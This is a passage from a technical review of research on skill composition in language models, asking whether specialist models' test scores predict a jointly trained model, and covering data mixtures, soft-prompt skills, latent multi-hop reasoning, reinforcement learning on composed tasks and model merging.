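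The advantage was much smaller in the Skill-it paper's largest experiment. A model with three billion parameters, trained on three billion additional tokens, averaged 64.4% accuracy on standard tests with the Skill-it mixture and 64.3% with equal shares of each source. *Aioli* (2024) later compared Skill-it with equal sampling on six collections of data. Skill-it had lower perplexity on five of them and about 0.55 higher on the sixth.

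### When broader data does not help

A joint model can also fail on data that contains every prerequisite. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on all five LEGO skills in unequal proportions, it got every question on skill 1 right but scored between 48% and 58% on the other four, where guessing gives 50%. A model trained on equal proportions scored about 98% on those four. Testing the five specialists would not have shown which proportions would work.

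The order of training can matter as well. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on simple facts about invented people, such as who instructs whom, and on questions that link several facts, such as who teaches Jennifer's instructor. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. For questions with two links, 20,000 training examples were enough. For questions with four links, a model that had not been trained on easier questions needed two million examples, and with one million it got only 6% right.

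Mixing in questions with two and three links helped only modestly, and the model still needed two million four-link questions. When Yao and colleagues instead trained in stages, from two links to four, 100,000 four-link questions were enough. On this task, a joint model trained on everything at once would fail in much the same conditions as the specialist. Mixed data was enough for most of Michaud's networks, so whether a specialist understates what the joint model can do depends on the task and on how the developer schedules the data.

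Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because a model that never succeeds earns no reward to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a path-finding task on graphs whose central point has ten branches. Every method it tested failed when the model trained on this task alone. Adding an easier version with five branches and shorter paths solved the problem, but two other easier versions did not. With those, the model learned the easier half of the data and made no progress on the rest. An easier task apparently helps only if it resembles the hard task closely enough.

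### Evidence from real language data

No experiment on real language data appears to show a failure as complete as the one on the 16-bit task, but the order in which language models acquire abilities gives some indirect evidence. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested versions of models saved at intervals during pretraining. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The tests included 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite ones, such as doing that and then writing the result in capitals. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a composite task reached the accuracy threshold no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it reached the threshold before at least one of its parts. These results cannot show that the composite tasks needed the simpler abilities, because no model was trained without them.

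Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, using the learning curves of other tasks with similar internal representations. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.11 when they used both simple and composite tasks, and 0.24 when they used only simple ones. The correlation with the true curves fell much less, so the simple tasks predicted the shape of a curve better than its height. Even within a single broadly trained model, predicting accuracy on a composite task from simple tasks alone left a large error.

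Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. When they moved some of the web text out of pretraining and mixed it into the fine-tuning data, keeping the total amount of each kind of data the same, the loss on the target skill fell. To match this improvement without the added web text, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code.

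In a related experiment, they improved the learning-rate schedule and moved some of the target data into pretraining. The best combination of the two changes was equivalent to using 4.8 times as much instruction data and about 2.5 times as much mathematics data. A model trained on the skills together can thus learn more from the same specialized data than one trained on them in sequence. However, these are gains in loss, and the models were too small to score above chance on actual tasks.

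Broader training can also hurt. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on one human language with models trained on equal parts of two. Its score is zero when the two-language model needs exactly twice as much total training to reach the same loss on the target language, and negative when the second language hurts. The average was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, based on 80 pairs measured directly and estimates for the others. Close relatives such as Spanish and Catalan did help each other, and *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that programming languages benefit from joint training, especially when their syntax is similar, as with JavaScript and TypeScript. But for a typical pair of human languages, a prediction based on the single-language model would overstate how well the joint model performs.

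### Specialists that start from a broad model

In practice, most specialist models start from a pretrained model that already has many simple skills. A mathematics specialist can then start out able to read English and probably do some arithmetic, so it is less likely to fail completely because it lacks a prerequisite. Michaud and colleagues found that starting from a broadly trained model helps even when the goal is a narrow one. They removed parts of a Llama model with one billion parameters and retrained the rest on Python. The pruned model reached a given loss with much less data than a network of the same size trained on Python from scratch.

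This head start disappears with enough training. Longpre and colleagues trained models on a single language, starting either from scratch or from a model pretrained on many languages. The pretrained models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Broad pretraining is therefore most useful for skills with little data of their own.

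A broadly pretrained base model may also lack some of what a specialist needs. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, mixing in general data improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque, both of which were probably rare in pretraining. The general data was added as extra training steps, so the models also differed in total training. The specialists trained without it still learned their skills, and their scores underestimated those of the broader models by only a few percent.

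## Do separately learned skills combine without joint practice?

The product rule assumes that a skill will still work when a task also calls for another one. A specialist's good score does not show this. In several experiments, researchers test the assumption by teaching a model each skill separately, then testing it on the combination without training it on that combination. Success rates range from below 1% to above 95%, and the scores on the separate skills explain little of the difference.

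### Two calls succeed where one fails

The most detailed test is *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), which stored each skill in a soft prompt. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. A soft prompt is a block of embeddings that training adjusts directly, so it need not correspond to any words. The model's weights stay fixed. Each skill was a block of 20 embeddings. To use two skills together, the researchers placed both blocks before the input, in order.

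Six of the skills transform strings of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, another swaps neighboring digits, and another replaces each digit with its remainder after division by three. The base models could already perform seven other operations, such as sorting and reversing. The researchers trained each new block on about 100,000 examples, alone or alongside these seven operations but never alongside another new block. Six other skills edit a record containing a name, a city and a total, for example by abbreviating the given name or adding 5 to the total.

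Shifting the string 26647378 left gives 66473782, and swapping the digits in each pair then gives 66747328. A model that skipped the shift would answer 62463787, and one that skipped the swap would answer 66473782.

Solo accuracy is the share of inputs that the model transforms correctly with a single block. One-call composition is the share it gets right when both blocks precede the input and it must give the final answer immediately. In the two-call version, the researchers run the model with the first block, then put its output into a new prompt with the second. The averages, over pairs of skills and three training runs, were:

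| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The product rule predicts about 100% for three of the digit models and 88.5% for the 7B model, where one skill failed to train properly in one run. Without that run, the 7B model's two-call average rises to 98.1%. The rule is almost exactly right when the model makes two calls but almost entirely wrong when it makes one. The larger Qwen models did no better than the smallest. However, a second call gives the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

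The errors followed no single pattern. On the digit tasks, the output matched the second skill applied alone in 8.5% to 12.0% of cases and the first skill alone in 0.8% to 4.6%, but more than half of the outputs fit no simple description. On the records, the earlier edit appeared in 60% to 72% of outputs and the later one in only 10% to 30%. Even a developer who expected the combination to fail could not have predicted which skill would be lost.

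The blocks fail to combine partly because they are fragile. When 20 empty positions separated a digit block from its input, the block's effect appeared in fewer than 20% of outputs for 63 of the 66 blocks tested. Retraining with random filler in half of the prompts made the blocks much less fragile. On the smallest Qwen model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and kept working after 20 positions of random filler, but median accuracy on pairs was still 0.3%.

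These experiments use small models and artificial tasks. More importantly for the developer's question, they store the skills in prompt blocks placed before the input of a frozen model. Joint training updates the model's own weights on all the data and can adjust the skills to one another, so a jointly trained model may not fail in the same way.

### A success that depends on the order

*Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) reported that separately trained blocks combine. *When Skills Fail to Compose* used its training method and base model, the smallest Qwen, so the two studies seem to contradict each other.

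Berthon and colleagues trained one block to shift digits to the right and another to replace even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. Without any training on the two blocks together, the model combined them more accurately than the same model did when given up to 100 written examples of each skill. According to estimates in the later paper, based on their published graph, accuracy fell from about 57% on two-digit strings to about 21% on eight-digit strings.

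The two operations give the same result in either order. Shifting 472 gives 247, and replacing the digits then gives 110. Replacing the digits first gives 101, and shifting then also gives 110. Berthon and colleagues therefore reported both orders together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the experiment with three training runs and reported each order separately. Accuracy was 12.5% to 13.6% with the shift first and 44.0% to 89.8% with the replacement first. In one run, accuracy was 48.0% for both orders combined, but 12.5% with the shift first and 86.1% with the replacement first.

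The new combined scores, between 27% and 49%, are in line with the original average of about 33%, so the studies agree on the measurements, but they differ on how much can be concluded from one pair of skills. In the later paper's main test on the smallest Qwen, replacing the digits and then shifting them scored 69.3%, the highest of the 27 ordered pairs. Most of the others scored close to zero, so a developer who had tested only this pair would have greatly overestimated the rest.

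Berthon and colleagues also tried a language task from Skill-Mix, the test of random skill combinations. They trained one block for modus ponens and one for statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is usually true of a group to one of its members) on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using 300 examples for each. With both blocks in the prompt, the model usually showed both skills in one text, while models trained on one skill usually missed the other. The later paper did not repeat this experiment. The task may be easier than the digit problems, in which the second operation uses the first one's result. The prompts also defined each skill in words and gave an example.

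Practice combining a skill with some operations seems to help it combine with others. When Berthon and colleagues trained the replacement block only on its own, it worked in 36% of cases when combined with a familiar operation missing from its training. Training it on examples with up to three operations raised that to 85%. For the shift block, the same change raised accuracy from 46% to 72%. They also trained the skills with LoRA, which makes small changes to the model's weights instead of its prompt. LoRA learned its training combinations almost perfectly but did worst with the missing operations. Specialists usually store their skills in weights too, so they may also combine poorly with operations missing from their training.

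### Writing out the intermediate step

A model that writes out its reasoning can read its own intermediate result, so it can do within one answer what the second call does. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, measured how much this matters, using facts instead of skills. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents. For example, one document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question then asks where Russ's spouse was born.

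The four models recalled the individual facts perfectly and answered most questions that combined them when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In training, they had practiced such questions, both with and without written reasoning, on 450 of the 693 invented couples. The test used the other 243, whose facts the models had learned only one at a time, and the practice in answering immediately did not carry over to them.

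One possible explanation is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order across its layers. A transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it produces. If Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Hay too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only the early layers of Llama on marriages and only later layers on birthplaces, but accuracy without written reasoning did not improve. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier studies of models' internal workings, which suggest instead that models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but fail to use it in their later layers.

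The weakness also appears after general pretraining, where *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a very simple two-step question about birth years. Without written reasoning, only the largest models, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, reached about 50% accuracy, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering with and without written reasoning narrows in larger models, so failures at this size may be weak evidence about much larger ones.

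Letting a model write out the steps is not enough, however. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to update chess positions after a move. The usual notation, FEN, describes the board in one line, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. The model handled an eight-row diagram more easily. After being trained to convert FEN to a diagram, make the move there and convert the result back, it got 91.2% of positions exactly right, compared with 61.3% for the best model that worked in FEN throughout.

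They then trained a joint model on the same three steps as separate tasks. It got 0.3% of positions right on the full procedure, or 0.4% when the three tasks used different chess positions. About 64% of individual rows were correct, but this doesn't indicate partial success, because copying the original position would get at least 75% right. A chess move changes at most two of the eight rows.

Weak component skills probably don't explain the failure. Another of their models scored 74.1% on updating positions in the notation and 90.8% on updating them in diagrams, but only 1.6% on the procedure that starts in one form and passes through the other. Adding 50,000 examples of the whole procedure raised this to 91.7%. The models could write as much reasoning as they needed, but the separate tasks apparently hadn't taught them when to move from one step to the next.

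### Giving the skills a common format

*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this failure to the form of the training examples. In ordinary single-skill data, the reasoning starts straight after the question and ends with the final answer. A model trained on several such datasets has seen no examples where one piece of reasoning follows another, so it usually reproduces the reasoning for one skill and stops.

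To address this, they made some training examples look like the second half of a longer solution. After the question, they inserted a string of random letters marked as an earlier step, and trained the model to write its reasoning after that. The letters carried no information about any other skill. At test time, they added a marker for the first step, let the model write, then added a marker for the last step and let it continue.

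The string tasks involved finding the next letter of the alphabet, joining letters together, and multiplying a letter's numerical code. A writing task based on Skill-Mix asked for a sentence that used one literary and one rhetorical device. Yin and colleagues compared the two formats in joint models and in models merged from separate specialists. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores on combinations that neither had trained on were:

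| Combined task | Joint, ordinary format | Joint, new format | Merged, ordinary format | Merged, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter and multiplication | 3.6% | 96.3% | 70.4% | 95.4% |
| Joining and next letter | 60.9% | 63.3% | 54.8% | 19.2% |
| Joining and multiplication | 72.1% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Literary and rhetorical devices | 42.0% | 49.0% | 29.8% | 39.6% |

The new format raised the joint model's score on the combined task from 3.6% to 96.3% without any examples of that task. The share of its answers that contained both kinds of reasoning rose from zero with the ordinary format to 98.9% with the new one. The model already had both skills but was not using them one after the other. The merged specialists scored 70.4% on the same task, which would have been a very poor forecast of the joint model's 3.6% with the ordinary format.

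Elsewhere the change had much less effect, and it seriously harmed one merged model. Using both kinds of reasoning also does not guarantee a better result. On joining and multiplication, the share of answers containing both rose from 32.1% to 81.3%, but accuracy rose by only about two points. On Llama 2 7B, an older model, the joint model's score for next letter and multiplication rose only from 5.0% to 18.7%. The method also requires the researchers to tell the model how many steps to take, which is part of what a second call does.

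Models have similar trouble when they learn the skills from examples in a prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested 12 open models with prompts containing examples of two simple operations, each with its own symbol, and usually a few examples of the two combined. For example, one operation replaces words with their opposites and another swaps two words, so "Rich Humble" should become "Poor Proud" and then "Proud Poor". More examples of the separate operations generally lowered accuracy on the combination. For a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when the number of examples of each operation rose from two to 30. The models tended to treat the combined question as another instance of whichever simple operation they had seen most, and performed only that one.

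Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples raised accuracy for seven of the 12 models and lowered it for five. Numbering the steps in every example, with question marks for any step a simple example lacked, gave higher accuracy than plain intermediate results for 11 of the 12. An example of swapping, for instance, had question marks for its first step, which showed where swapping belonged in the sequence. Each prompt in that comparison included two combined examples, so the models did not work out the structure entirely from the simple ones.

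Ordinary language can also serve as a common format. For the record-editing skills, *When Skills Fail to Compose* replaced the soft prompts with short documents, each with a procedure and two worked examples. When the two skills edited different fields, the 7B model's one-call accuracy averaged 91.7%, compared with 1.2% for the soft prompts. The documents also give the model more information, and without the worked examples the average was 49.1%. Accuracy was still much lower in one call than in two for all six of the harder pairs, in which both skills changed the total and their order mattered. Loading the documents for all six skills, instead of only the two in use, cut accuracy on the pairs that edited different fields to between 41% and 62%.

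### Whether the parts have met before

The soft prompts could work with some other operations in one call. The digit skills had a median accuracy of 100% on every base model when combined with familiar operations. But unlike the new blocks, those operations were ones the base model had learned in pretraining and the digit skills had been trained alongside.

To compare two versions of the same operation, the researchers trained a new block to reverse digits, which the base model could already do. They placed either the built-in reverse operation or the new block after a digit skill. With the built-in version, the digit skill's effect was visible in at least 96.9% of outputs. With the new block, it was visible in fewer than 20% for 16 of the 18 trained skills, although the block reversed eight-digit strings perfectly by itself.

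They then retrained each digit skill next to other frozen learned blocks. The median accuracy with those partners rose to 98.0% on the smallest Qwen and 95.3% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Next, they replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but median accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, respectively. Median accuracy was 0% with operations that the skill had never practiced alongside.

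This result is the strongest evidence against forecasting from separate tests. With solo accuracies of at least 90%, the product rule predicts at least 81% both before and after the replacement. No other formula based on those scores could do much better, because blocks with nearly the same scores gave opposite results. Training on the combinations afterwards did not make a skill generally compatible with new partners either. In one set of skills on the smallest Qwen, training on 256 examples of each combination brought the trained pairs to 90.4% accuracy, but pairs with a new partner reached only 10.4%.

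Skills do not always need to be trained together to combine. The learned reverse block was at least 98% accurate when combined with an operation that adds one to each digit, even though that operation had been absent from its training. Balesni and colleagues found similar exceptions with facts. Their models could answer without written reasoning when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and often when only one fact was invented. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. Pretraining presents facts about Python in many contexts, which may make them easier to connect to a new fact, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

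Multiplying the specialists' scores gives a developer a reasonable first estimate if the system runs the skills in separate calls and passes a readable result from one to the next, as many tool-using agents do. If one model has to combine the skills in a single answer, the developer also needs to check whether the model can write out the intermediate result, whether the second skill can use that result in the form the first produces, and whether any training data shows the two skills used together. Mathematics, code and tool use probably often appear together in pretraining text, so they should combine more easily than two sets of invented digit operations.

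## What practice on some combinations adds

A joint model's training data usually includes some tasks that need two or more skills at once, which a specialist's data lacks. Practice on those tasks may carry over to combinations that the data never included. Predictions based on the specialists' scores would then underestimate the joint model's performance, by an amount that can't be determined from those scores alone.

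### Learning from texts that combine skills

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* tested this with Skill-Mix, in which a model writes a short text using *k* randomly chosen language skills. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept those that earned full marks: 4,077 with one skill, 6,277 with two and 3,603 with three. The texts with two or three skills used only 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic and common sense, appeared only in the one-skill texts.

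The researchers fine-tuned two models from 2023 on these texts and then asked them to combine the 48 skills they had practiced only singly. The models earned full marks on these shares of the prompts:

| Model and training texts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, no fine-tuning | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, one skill | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
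| Llama-2-13B, one to three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, no fine-tuning | 85% | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, one skill | 97% | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | 97% | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Both fine-tuned versions of Mistral scored 97% on single skills, so the product rule predicts that both would score 91% on sets of three. Their actual scores were 20% and 49%. The difference between the two versions came from practice at combining other skills, which no test of single skills could detect.

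Each training text also helped more when it contained more skills. Llama-2 scored 30% on sets of three skills drawn from all 101 after training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which had three skills, compared with 17% after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the answers, which might have favored the fine-tuned models. Grades from Claude 3 Opus were higher but showed the same pattern. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, so small differences in the table may be noise.

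### Two experiments with reinforcement learning

Those models had examples to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning only rewards a model's own answers when they pass a check. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

The researchers used 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels or doubling every character, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved problems with the definitions in view. The researchers then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so that it had to memorize what each function does. Next, they trained three copies of the model with reinforcement learning, again without definitions. One copy practiced single functions, another practiced pairs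 such as func_2(func_16(x)), and the third practiced both. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the reinforcement learning.

The copy that practiced single functions reached about 90% on them but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer chains. In the copies that practiced pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Repeatedly fine-tuning a copy on its own correct answers to the same pairs worked much less well, reaching 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on chains of three.

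Practice on string functions also helped with arithmetic. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%. Neither version of this training used Countdown puzzles. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

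In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by shuffled symbols. Some problems gave a starting value and a series of operations to apply, while others gave the result and asked for the starting value. Composed problems chained several of these together, with each answer used in the next.

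Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one on data that included two-part composed problems and one on data without them. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The model that had already seen composed problems improved substantially. The other did not improve at all, although it had learned the separate skills. They concluded that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not teach it from scratch, and they noted the tension with Yuan's result.

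### Model, task or data?

The two designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Task | String functions | Arithmetic with shuffled symbols |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 116,000, used twice | 2,048, used 20 times |
| Reinforcement learning problems | 50,000, with one or two functions | 1,024, with three to five parts |
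| Attempts per problem | 16 | 8 |

Both studies also found that models trained on some two-part problems could handle longer chains, while models trained on none failed to combine their skills. The open question is whether the two-part problems can come during reinforcement learning or have to come before it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not test this, because their reinforcement learning started with three-part problems.

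The size of the base model probably does not explain the difference. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, on writing programs that transform colored grids using 119 basic operations. When the models had been fine-tuned only on one-step programs, reinforcement learning produced no successful two-step programs. The paper gives one figure for this test rather than one per model, but the result suggests that a larger model is not enough to make two-step programs succeed.

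The task may matter more. Yuan's problems use nested function calls, which Llama had probably seen often in code and may already have known how to read. Guessing is also a bigger problem in the arithmetic task, where a blind guess is right one time in 11, so training would sometimes reward faulty reasoning. A lucky guess at a transformed string is much less likely. Still, the string task does not make composition automatic, since Yuan's model stayed below 25% on pairs after practicing only single functions.

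The choice of training problems seems the most likely explanation. Reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan's model already solved about 5% of chains of three before reinforcement learning, and pairs are easier. At that rate, 16 independent attempts would include at least one success 56% of the time. Krishnamurthy's second model had never seen a composed problem and started on problems with three to five parts, so it may rarely have produced a correct chain. Reinforcement learning on two-part problems in the arithmetic task would test this explanation, but neither paper reports trying it.

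Other experiments also suggest that earlier training matters. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer pretrained on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps learned to solve new problems through reinforcement learning. Before that, it had rarely solved them, even with many more attempts. This fits both Yuan's result and Krishnamurthy's, because the pretraining data already contained chains.

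How far reinforcement learning extends a skill also depends on whether the model has to find the right combination itself. Yuan's prompts name the functions and their order, whereas Ma and Anand's models saw only input-output examples and had to work out which operations to use. For those models, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on two-step programs added only 2.1 percentage points on two-step problems, and results on three and four steps stayed flat.

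A similar contrast appears between mathematics and programming. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that required both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of composed training problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found much better transfer in programming, where success on some new combinations of skills rose from near zero to 60–70%. It gives a different but compatible explanation, which is that the programs could be combined by merging their parts, while the mathematics problems required new reasoning steps.

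### Which new combinations benefit

New combinations can have new structures as well as longer chains, and Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) distinguished the two in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three and four numbers, after removing every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or extended it, such as A/B + C + D. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still learned to produce these solutions, starting with the three-number form.

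The base model could already write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model when to use a structure it could already produce. Learning this is a weaker result than inventing a new structure, but a forecast based on the base model's answers would have missed it.

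The structure of a solution also affected its difficulty. Park and colleagues found that when the 1.5-billion-parameter model used four-number expressions with division as the main operation, it was right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left and one on the right, and 61% with one on the left and three on the right, as in A/(B − C/D). All these expressions use three operations, so counting steps alone would predict that they are equally hard. The difference was smaller for the seven-billion-parameter model, which was right 91%, 83% and 80% of the time, respectively.

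Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, extended this work to ordinary mathematics problems. They joined two problems by replacing a number in the second with a value that depends on the first answer. If the first answer is X = 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, the joined problem replaces the 1 with Y and states that Y is 6 less than X. They trained Qwen3 base models by reinforcement learning on either single problems or joined pairs, then tested them on chains of three:

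| Model | Trained on single problems | Trained on joined pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.27% | 69.39% | 29.1 |
| 8B | 46.42% | 73.73% | 27.3 |
| 14B | 70.09% | 80.35% | 10.3 |
| 30B | 58.49% | 78.38% | 19.9 |

Unlike the models in the string experiment, these models could already solve many chains without practice on joined problems, probably because ordinary mathematics often takes several steps. Practice on pairs still made a large difference. The 30B model did worse than the 14B model, possibly because the 30B model uses only part of its network for each token.

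Putting two problems in one training example helped only when one depended on the other, so including two skills in an example is not the same as practicing their combination. With 12,000 training prompts in each case, the 4B model averaged 28.1% on standard tests after training on single problems and 30.3% after training on joined pairs. When Xu and colleagues put the problems in each pair side by side without connecting them, the average fell to 24.8%.

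### Why single steps reveal so little

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated three sources of difficulty in tasks involving data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a computer, such as lists and search trees. In the simplest tasks, the model repeatedly inserted items. The next type mixed insertions and deletions, so the model had to switch between skills. The hardest tasks split into branches, and the model had to combine the branches' results, some from much earlier in its work.

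For each type, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on complete tasks, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations helped slightly when the task repeated one operation and hardly at all when it required switching between operations. On the branching tasks, the copy trained on single operations was nearly perfect at those operations, but its accuracy on complete tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the tasks grew longer. The copy trained on complete tasks did much better on them and about as well on single operations. Llama-3.1-8B, which Yuan and colleagues also used, and OLMo-3-7B showed the same asymmetry on the switching tasks.

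He and colleagues derive an upper limit on failure that helps explain this. Let ε be the model's error rate on the single operations it practiced. For each situation that can arise in a task, divide the number of times a correct run is expected to meet it by its share of the single-operation training data. If *C* is the largest of these ratios, then

Pr(failure on the whole task) ≤ C × ε

Suppose a task has ten steps and ε is 1%. If the training data contains every situation in the same proportion as the full task, *C* is 10 and the failure rate is at most 10%, close to the 9.6% that the product rule gives. If one situation is five times rarer in training than in the task, *C* is 50 and the limit rises to 50%. The actual failure rate may be much lower, but the single-operation score no longer guarantees it. Branching tasks can create situations that never occur in single-operation data, such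 as a choice between several possible next steps. The limit then does not apply, so even a perfect score on single operations does not guarantee any success rate on the full task.

Predicting component skills from performance on combined tasks is easier than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the task, a model that fails 5% of complete tasks can get the first step wrong at most 5% of the time. Good results on combined tasks are therefore evidence of good component skills, at least in the situations those tasks cover.

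A small test on tool use gave similar results. Training on requests that needed one call to a software tool did not carry over well to requests that needed several, while training on several calls worked for both. However, the models improved only modestly on tasks that also required a new skill, such as working in several dimensions.

Even practice on many combinations can leave large gaps. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) trained models on language tasks that included combinations, then tested them on new ones. On SCAN, which translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions, Llama-3.1-8B translated only 11.9% of longer commands correctly after supervised fine-tuning. Adding reinforcement learning raised this to between 18.5% and 23.4%, depending on the reward. On COGS, which translates English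 sentences into logical statements, the same model scored 81.1% after fine-tuning and at most 83.9% with reinforcement learning.

### What a forecast has to include

A forecast needs to account for any composed tasks in the full training run, even if they are a tiny share of the data. When Ma and Anand increased the number of two-step programs in their fine-tuning data from zero to 250, the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 0% to 33.6%. The successes covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, so the models had not simply memorized a few pairs.

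Some training examples appear to combine skills but don't require it, so counting such examples is not enough. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically gives the same result as a single half-turn, so a model can learn the example without combining two steps. Ma and Anand filtered out programs with such shortcuts and chose inputs that ruled out simpler solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered programs solved 18.3% of two-step problems, compared with 0.6% for one trained on programs with shortcuts. A developer would have to check whether the combined tasks in the training data require both skills, which is much harder for ordinary text than for grid programs.

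The developer could also test the starting model on combined tasks before reinforcement learning, giving it many attempts at each. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out that two base models with similar overall accuracy may respond very differently to the same post-training, depending on which skills they have and what prevents them from combining those skills. Occasional success on a combination would suggest that reinforcement learning could make the model succeed at it more often.

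However, the starting model's success over repeated attempts does not set a ceiling on what training can achieve. On chains of five string functions, Yuan's model trained on single functions and pairs outscored the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. But in Ma and Anand's experiment, the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared at 256 attempts or more.

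A more direct approach is to train two small joint models, one on the specialists' pooled data and one on the same data plus some composed tasks, and test both on combinations neither has seen. If their results differ greatly, the specialists' scores are a poor basis for the forecast unless the developer knows which composed tasks the full run will include. The combinations should vary in structure as well as length, since Park's and He's models did much better on some structures than on others.

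## Merging models trained on parts of the data to predict a model trained on all of it

The forecasts so far used only the specialists' test scores. A developer who has trained specialists also has their weights, and can average them into a merged model and test it. Merging takes almost no computation, so if the merged model behaves like the joint model, the developer can try hundreds of combinations of data without training a joint model on any of them.

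### A test on scientific papers

Na and colleagues pretrained a model with 130 million parameters on 42 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia articles. They then trained copies of it, each for one billion tokens on a different part of their collection, such as physics papers from a certain period or Wikipedia articles on one topic. They also trained one model on each of 50 random pairs of scientific parts, 50 random triples, and 20 pairs of Wikipedia topics, to serve as the models to be predicted.

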